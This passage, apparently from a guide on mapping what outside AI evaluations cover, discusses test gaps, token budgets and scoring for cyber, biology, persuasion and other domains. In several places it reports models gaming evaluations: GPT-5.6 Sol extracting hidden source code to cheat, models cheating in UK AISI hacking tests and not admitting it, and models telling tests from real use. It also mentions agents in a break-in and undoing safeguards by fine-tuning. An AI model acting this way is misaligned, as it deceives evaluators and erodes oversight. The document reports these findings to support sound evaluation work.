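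This calculation gives each model a single ability value, so it doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 91.4 and 90.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, but 21.4 and 38.1 percent on ExploitBench. CAISI says it chose the method because it is simple and predicts well. It also calculates a separate score for cyber security, and the official should use that score, which puts GLM-5.2 close to Claude Opus 4.6.

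CAISI also says that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. The results table offers limited support for this claim. It includes only one other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no ExploitBench score and whose CTF-Archive score CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks. The cyber score also draws on older benchmarks, so there may be more evidence than the table contains, and the word "probably" seems right.

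The same check works on a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. But on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private to keep them out of training data, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark.

### Filling gaps from other reports

Another evaluation of the same model can fill an empty cell. Two weeks after CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 included GLM-5.2's result on the 32-step attack across a network of about 20 machines. The model reached step 11 on average, according to NIST. This partly fills the official's row for movement between machines, although the simulated network has no active defenders.

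UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, covers multi-stage attack scenarios and a search for flaws in real targets, but reports that the model did best on tasks with a narrow technical goal.

A second report can also correct a misreading of the first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. This appears to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, but those requests openly stated their malicious purpose. When CAISI asked for hands-on exploit development without stating such a purpose, it also saw no refusals. An entry that reads only "refuses cyber misuse" would omit this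 distinction.

Each result taken from another report needs its source and date, because scores for the same model and benchmark can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the later Kimi K3 report, or 24.4 percent according to The Decoder. Neither report explains the difference. A comparison of Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 should take both scores from the Kimi K3 report, where the gap is about 8 points. Using the earlier GLM-5.2 score instead would widen the gap to almost 11 points.

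Government reports may not include any of the results that are useful to a company choosing an AI model for office work. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the model scored 27 percent on a test of banking tasks, which CAISI did not run.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai has since announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find software flaws. The new model needs its own map, and the cyber rows are the least suitable to copy from the old one.

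### Why no map is complete

Suppose an evaluator wants to test ten domains in five languages, with four tool settings, three computing budgets and safeguards either on or off. That makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 cells. With only 20 tasks per cell, each attempted once, the evaluation would require 24,000 task runs. Testing all ten domains under one set of conditions each would fill ten cells, or less than 1 percent of the total.

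Each further condition multiplies the number of cells, so three model versions would turn 1,200 cells into 3,600. Burden (2024) explains in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. Capabilities can also combine in ways that no list includes. Burden's example is a model that solves an equation through Latin poetry, which neither the mathematics row nor the languages row would cover. Even a single cell contains endless variations, and a model that finds its way through one maze may fail in another.

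A larger testing budget cannot fill every cell of the map. The number of empty cells is also a poor measure of an evaluation's quality, partly because many cells would give almost the same result as their neighbours.

### Choosing the cells that matter

The threat model removes most of the 1,200 cells. The hospital official needs only the cyber domain, and only the conditions an attacker can create. The attacker would choose the best tools and the largest budget, so the official can drop the weaker settings. If the official also starts with one language, two cells remain, one with safeguards on and one with them off. Splitting each by the three steps of the attack gives six cells.

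The EU code's definition of "model" is a useful guide to choosing which versions to cover. It includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. For a closed model, the official would want tests with safeguards on, to represent the public product, and with safeguards off, to represent what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed. For an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, the attacker can remove the safeguards, so the official can drop the cells with safeguards on and keep the other three.

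The official should then ask whether the attacker needs the model's help with each step. Criminals can already buy software that locks files for ransom, so it would hardly slow them down if the model couldn't write it. The steps left to consider are getting into a computer and moving between machines.

The EU code lists features that make a risk worse, such as harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, is irreversible, or can be caused on a large scale by a few people. Cells for harms with these features take priority. An empty cell for biological weapons is more urgent than one for mathematics, even though CAISI's assessment has three mathematics benchmarks and no test of whether the model's biology is correct.

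## Capabilities that outside evaluations commonly leave untested

A second report can fill a gap in the first only if somebody ran the missing test, and many evaluations omit the same tests. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reported that every risk domain had far fewer tests than it needed, and that the existing tests were spot checks on a few threat scenarios. Apollo acknowledged that this was its own reading of informal conversations with developers, academics and government institutes. Later studies counted what the tests and reports contain.

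### What public question sets cover

In August 2025 Prandi and colleagues published an analysis of 194,955 questions from six AI benchmarks. They chose five from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report using in their public documentation, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The largest is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, a test of social bias. A language model compared every question with 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the EU code, and one question could count towards several categories. The final code has a fourteenth capability, serious infringement of fundamental rights.

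| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state false things as fact | 104,640 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomous operation | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
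| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

To check the method, human experts labelled 597 of the questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models with these labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the labels most closely. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases in which two judges agree and c is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

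Those scores are good, but they are weak evidence of accuracy on the rare categories. If only 31 questions concern hacking, a sample drawn this way would contain about 0.1 of them on average. The model could be poor at recognising hacking questions and still agree well with the experts overall. The zeros in the table may therefore be slightly wrong. But a few hundred missed questions would be less than one percent of the total, so the overall pattern would change little.

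The study's total number of questions is more doubtful. It counts 115,700 MMLU questions, which appears to include training questions that evaluators do not use to score models. The public dataset has 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions, 285 worked examples and 99,842 auxiliary training questions, which add up to exactly 115,700. If so, about half of the study's material is not test questions. Removing that material would change the study's percentages, but categories with no questions would still have none.

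Some of the larger counts overstate coverage. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 245 of the 277 questions on physical systems and is unlikely to show whether a model can operate a robot. Prandi and colleagues also found 9,502 questions on processing images, audio and other media, but warn that most only describe a picture in words. They calculate that 88.2 percent of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's four named risks, but this figure includes questions about false statements and social bias. Only the 642 questions in the table concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

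The study also covers only some of the tests that companies and evaluators use. It leaves out SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and SecureBio's biology tests, although both appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. It also includes no agent tests, in which a model has to carry out a task, though government institutes rely heavily on them for cyber security. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Their count is weak evidence about what outside evaluators leave untested, though it is strong evidence against a company that cites only the six question sets as proof of safety.

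### Social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained a developer's results for its own and other companies' models. The researchers scored all of them on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

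The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only a developer can say with authority where its data came from, what training cost or how it treated its moderators. Interviewees said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

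Part of the difference in rigour may come from how the researchers selected their sources. They kept only peer-reviewed third-party studies, while the developers' material included blog posts and press releases. The difference in subject matter is harder to explain by selection.

Most of the seven subjects are not capabilities, but unequal performance is closely related to capability. A model may answer medical questions well for most patients and badly for a minority, and its average score would not show this. Reports from the security-focused institutes rarely cover such differences. Reuel and colleagues looked at any reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo, but excluded them because they dealt with other domains, such as biosecurity.

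### Languages other than English

CAISI did not say whether it tested GLM-5.2 in languages other than English, and an English-only test can be misleading about both safeguards and capability. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a small experiment run in September. Gaikwad put 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop.

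The 25 requests about copyright were dropped because they turned out to measure capability rather than safeguards. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba, so its failure to produce Yoruba lyrics did not show that its safeguards worked. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other five languages. Across those five languages, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3 percent.

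Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.13 percent of the time. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 375 answers come from the same 75 requests in five translations. A more serious weakness is that no native speaker checked the labels. If the labelling program makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English, some of the difference is measurement error. Gaikwad also tested only one small model, and fairly describes the study as an existence proof.

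The experiment measures safeguards, so it does not show that an English test misses a dangerous skill. The copyright requests suggest that a good English score may instead overstate what a model can do in a language it handles poorly. A health ministry in Nigeria would need a capability test in Yoruba to find out whether a chatbot can advise patients in that language, and a safeguard test in Yoruba to find out whether it refuses dangerous requests.

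### Cyber security

Outside evaluators test hacking more than the 31 questions in the six public sets suggest. CAISI, UK AISI and private companies such as Irregular all publish results from tests in which a model attacks a practice system. But there are still gaps in coverage, such as the later steps of a hospital attack, as the GLM-5.2 map showed. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 assessment also had no active defenders. In a real hospital, staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the machine.

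Attacks that combine several skills are also easy to miss. For example, a criminal can obtain a password by deceiving an employee, which requires persuasion as well as technical knowledge. An evaluator that tests hacking on practice computers and persuasion in political conversations could publish good results on both without testing this attack. An official making a table of evaluation coverage should give it its own row.

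### Biology

Evaluators have put more effort into biology than the 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons suggest. Their methods range from written questions to work in a real laboratory, and their results depend heavily on the method.

Written questions are the cheapest kind of test, but many have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed such tests for the research organisation RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, using item response theory, the method CAISI used for its overall score. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, although a set of difficult tasks still separates the models. In the simplest version of this theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A task that the model solves half the time gives 0.25,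 and one it solves 99 percent of the time gives about 0.01. A benchmark full of easy tasks can therefore fill a row on a coverage map while providing almost no information about the newest models.

An uplift study measures the threat more directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of four benchmarks. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

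*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks. Three of these, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, represent the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein. The companies' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers, were off.

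Only four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI did somewhat better on individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it, though chance could explain this difference too. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

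The result is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on complete novices, but it does not rule out a moderate effect, which can matter when the harm is severe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it.

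The two studies also measured different things. A computer task requires a correct answer, while a laboratory task also requires clean technique and practice at recognizing healthy cells. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and novices could not always recognize the errors.

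The trial left several conditions untested. The laboratory supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The trial did not include trained scientists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It also predates models released since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

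### Chemistry

Evaluators often name chemical and biological weapons together, but tests of one do not cover the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, shows how the depth of testing can differ. Its evidence on biological weapons includes tests of knowledge, agent tasks, refusals and a trial with human participants. It measures knowledge relevant to chemical security with 408 four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25 percent. The developer notes that this benchmark does not show whether the model would give dangerous help in a conversation. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, similarly criticizes most existing tests of scientific hazards for checking whether a model can recall facts, when real misuse requires more than that.

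Scale AI developed the DualChem benchmark with CAISSI to try to improve on existing evaluations. According to FedScoop, experts wrote its questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, so the same answer could help a drug company or a poisoner. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent models from learning them in training. The best models answered about two-thirds of them correctly.

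The models were worse at judging risk than at chemistry. They often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results concern the models' tendencies and safeguards rather than the capability that the accuracy figures measure.

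Scale says it wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model, but the published figures cover models answering questions on their own, so they cannot show that gain. In the biology studies, the models were more accurate than the novices who used them, and success on a computer did not carry over to the laboratory. Chemistry would need its own trials with people, and DualChem could help researchers choose which models to include.

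One argument for giving chemistry less attention than biology is that a pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals is limited by how much someone makes and releases, as a participant in the forum discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* concedes. This is a good reason to test biology first, but biology results still aren't evidence about chemistry. The opinion piece *Mind the Chemical Gap* identifies another omission, the skills defenders need. It proposes giving a model fragments of public information, such as an odd customs record or a picture of a factory, and scoring whether it detects a weapons programme without raising false alarms. A customs agency would learn more from that test than from another set of questions about synthesis.

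### Persuasion

UK AISI and the University of Oxford have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than the public question sets have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers, most of whom could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

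The AI models were more persuasive than every group. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and coaching the debaters did not close the gap. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information a model can deliver. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

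In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after four and a half months.

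This is strong evidence about short written conversations between strangers. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and talked for a median of 10 to 14 minutes, so someone who ignores unwanted messages might react differently. The experiments did not cover voice or video, friends and colleagues, or an AI that returns every week for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several of these limits. The lack of repeated contact seems the most important, because a small effect that fades could still add up if the conversations continue.

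The study tested particular versions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and is not a routine check of new models. Later models may be more or less persuasive, so a report on a new model that omits persuasion still leaves a gap, even though a good method for testing it exists.

### AI research, self-replication, groups of agents and physical systems

Evaluators often use programming tests as a substitute for tests of AI research ability. Apollo Research gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from public software projects. A significant number turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, so other researchers produced a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified. Even a flawless programming test would not show whether a model can choose a promising question, design an experiment or recognise a misleading result. METR's longer agent tasks are closer to real work, but only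 up to a certain length.

Self-replication would require a model to obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep the copy running. Written questions cannot establish whether a model can do all this. A full test on real systems would be dangerous because the model might succeed, so evaluators need a simulation of the outside world or separate tests for each step. A model that passes every separate test might still be unable to link the steps together. Evading human oversight is similarly hard to test, because the model has to get past an actual monitoring system. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring did not measure this ability, because a METR staff member carried out the attacks.

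Tests of a single model can miss what a group of agents can do. Agents may divide up the work, check each other's results or share a password that one of them finds. They may also get in each other's way, so a group can be more or less capable than a model tested alone. Many of OpenAI's agents were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the concern is not just theoretical. METR and Redwood Research learned about the group's behaviour by investigating the incident afterwards, whereas a planned test would vary the number of agents and compare the results.

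Of the eight domains, physical systems have the weakest public evidence. Without the BBQ questions, the six question sets contain 32 questions on physical systems, all in writing. The biology trial doesn't fill this gap, because people did the manual work. Hong and colleagues say their estimates may not apply to models connected to laboratory automation tools. These tools would remove the obstacle that seems to have held the novices back.

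### The domains compared

The table lists the public tests by outside evaluators that this section describes, or the nearest substitute where it describes none. The last column gives the most likely reasons for the remaining gap.

| Domain | Public tests | What they leave out | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular | Active defenders; attacks that combine hacking with deceiving staff | Difficulty, secrecy |
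| Biology | Hong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Trained scientists in the laboratory; complete projects; newer models | Cost, secrecy |
| Chemistry | Scale AI with CAISSI | Laboratory work; people with and without AI | Cost, secrecy |
| AI research | METR's agent tasks; programming benchmarks | Choosing questions; long projects | Difficulty, cost |
| Self-replication | Nothing in the six question sets; specialists' tests are often confidential | The full chain of steps on realistic systems | Difficulty, secrecy |
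| Persuasion | UK AISI with Oxford | Voice and video; existing relationships; repeated contact | Cost, mandate |
| Groups of agents | Nothing in the six question sets; METR and Redwood investigated one incident | Planned comparisons of groups and single agents | Difficulty, cost |
| Physical systems | A few written questions | Robots and laboratory equipment | Cost, mandate |

### Difficulty, cost, secrecy and mandate

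Who could close a gap depends on why it exists. Some capabilities are so difficult to test that nobody yet has a convincing method. Self-replication is an example, and the problem may be getting worse in other domains. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. For these gaps, more money helps only by paying for research that may not succeed.

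Some capabilities go untested because few evaluators can afford the methods that would test them. The 153 participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours of paid time, before counting staff or equipment. A trial of that size cannot fit into the days before a release. Building tests is also expensive. Apollo wrote that one good set can occupy a small team for months, and that running tests is often only a small part of the total effort, perhaps 10 percent. Scale and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark appeared 20 months later.

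Evaluators can keep their questions, their results or the existence of a test secret. Private questions are often desirable, as in DualChem's case, and there are good reasons to withhold a result that would help criminals choose a model. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board weigh the risks of publication before they released their study. Evaluators can take all these precautions and still disclose which domains they tested, although a government may want to withhold that information when the choice of domain would reveal a specific threat.

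A gap in the mandate arises when an evaluator could run and afford a test, but the test is someone else's job. Social bias and unequal performance, for example, fall outside CAISI's focus on national security. This is often the easiest gap to fill, because a university or another institute may already have the answer. The official can ask the evaluator why it left a domain out, since the next step depends on whether the evaluator doesn't know how to test the domain or isn't responsible for it.

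### Do institutes test more than they publish?

Maps of public evidence can understate the work of government institutes. The American centre, for example, kept testing models after it stopped publishing its assessments. Prandi and colleagues argue that a confidential test is not part of public accountability. Such a test may help a government protect its own networks, but a hospital cannot use it without knowing about it.

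Unpublished tests are likely in cyber security, biology and chemistry, which are within CAISI's stated focus and produce sensitive results. A large hidden programme on robots or long-term persuasion is less plausible, especially given the centre's small budget. UK AISI covers a wider range of domains, as its persuasion study shows.

Outsiders can partly check which capabilities an evaluation covered without seeing its results. They can ask the evaluator whether it tested a domain, on which version of the model and in which month. They can also look for published methods, although an institute's paper on persuasion shows only that it knows how to test persuasion, not that it tested the model in question. The developer's system card may name the outside evaluators and the subjects they tested. Outsiders can compare this with the evaluators' own accounts and ask about any differences.

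Confirmation that testing took place doesn't show how good the test was. It could have been a two-hour run of multiple-choice questions or a month of work by experts. If the evaluator won't comment, the entry on the official's map stays "not stated".

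## Checking the conditions under which a capability was tested

A capability marked "tested" on a coverage map may not actually have been tested. In April 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). The model failed to complete it. But according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

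Test conditions can mislead in the same way. For each condition, the table gives a question to ask and the error to expect if the condition doesn't match real use.

| Condition | Question to put to the report | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | How many tokens did each attempt get, and was the score still rising at the limit? | Score too low |
| Number of attempts | How many attempts were there, and does the score count the first, the best or the average? | Too low for an attacker who can retry; too high for a user who can't tell which answer is right |
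| Prompts and tools | Which tools did the model have, and did anyone adapt the set-up to it? | Too low for a skilled attacker |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and how many failures were refusals? | Too low with safeguards on; too high for the public product with them off |
| Further training | Did the evaluator train the model further? | Too low, especially for open-weight models |
| Task length | How many tasks are as long as the longest that the model can supposedly handle? | Unknown beyond the longest tasks |
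| Realism | Which real obstacles are missing? | Usually too high |
| Version | Which checkpoint did the evaluator test, and what has changed since? | Either direction |

### Computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. The agent spends tokens trying an approach, detecting that it has failed and trying another. If it reaches the limit before completing the task, the evaluator records a failure, even if the next approach would have worked.

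A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

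The benefit of raising inference compute limits varies greatly between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the limits typical of published evaluations with larger ones, and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
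| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small, but the researchers less than doubled the typical limits, which are already high, so budget may still matter for software. UK AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 percent.

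HealthBench is an exception, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. A low computing limit would therefore be a serious weakness in the hospital official's hacking test, but probably not in a test of medical advice.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with Irregular in which each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each, so the model would pass a 20 percent danger threshold at roughly 14 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped at 2 million would report that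 the model was well below the threshold.

Criminals could afford the larger budget. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators pay more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each.

Low token limits can still be useful for comparing models over time, as long as the evaluator states them. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit can understate their improvement over older ones. Reports are most informative when they show scores at several token limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's simulated networks, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

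### Number of attempts

An evaluation can miss a model's occasional successes if it runs too few attempts, or obscure them if it reports only an average. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which its average of 22 steps does not show. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces another set of simulated networks, also reports that results varied greatly from run to run.

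Evaluators may also let a model submit several answers within one run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers and counted a run as successful if any of them was correct. This raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with counting only the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they didn't.

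The relevant figure depends on whether real users would get such feedback. A criminal finds out at once whether a stolen password works, but a patient who receives five different answers to a medical question has no easy way to pick the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

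### Prompts and tools

The software around a model, called a scaffold, gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. In long runs, it may also summarise earlier work so that the model can continue when the record becomes too long to read at once. A model without these aids may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. The prompt can also affect scores. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a custom prompt changed the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent.

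Tools can have a much larger effect. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) describes two RAND studies that used the same hacking challenges. In the first, people had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, not even participants with technical backgrounds. In the second, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

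The models also improved between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But it shows that a result for people using a chatbot can become a poor guide to what people can do with an agent.

The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which covers trials in government cyber defence, emphasises the set-up even more. It concludes that many leading models scan code about equally well when people divide the work into small, well-defined tasks. That finding may not apply to long attacks. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

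Evaluators don't always have time to adapt the set-up to each model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that the institute did not adapt its set-up to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that its results probably underestimate both models slightly. Readers can allow for this weakness because the institute disclosed it.

### Safeguards and further training

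Refusals can lower a capability score, but evaluators can sometimes get around them easily. In the same tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and UK AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the tasks a few times.

An evaluator could measure how much safeguards change a closed model's score by running the same tasks on versions with and without them. METR had the opportunity to do this with GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards.

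Further training, or fine-tuning, means training a finished model on extra examples, such as solved problems from one field. It can add skills or undo safeguards. UK AISI notes that refusal training in open-weight models is often easy to reverse.

In October 2026, UK AISI reported on a different protection for open-weight protein models, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The method was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. Both findings concern protections, and neither shows how many points further training would add to a hacking score. If an evaluator tested an open-weight model only as released, the official should treat this as a gap of unknown size.

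### Task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs.

Evaluators estimate such horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when t equals h and, if b is 1, 80 percent when t is a quarter of h. METR's 50 percent horizons are therefore not directly comparable with UK AISI's 80 percent horizons.

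The curve is reliable only at task lengths where there are enough tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR cannot measure a horizon of several days with any precision.

The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a few long tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

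| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the range in the second row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by the developer, OpenAI, that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

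UK AISI's tasks have a similar ceiling. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in May 2026 the longest hacking task in the set it uses for time horizons took 12 human hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute wrote that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is longer than that 12-hour task, so it is an extrapolation unless the institute has added longer tasks. Both organisations' tasks are far shorter than an attack that would take a person several weeks.

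UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of UK AISI's hacking tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected those results. A report should state who checked for cheating and how the evaluator scored it.

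### Realism and "The Last Ones"

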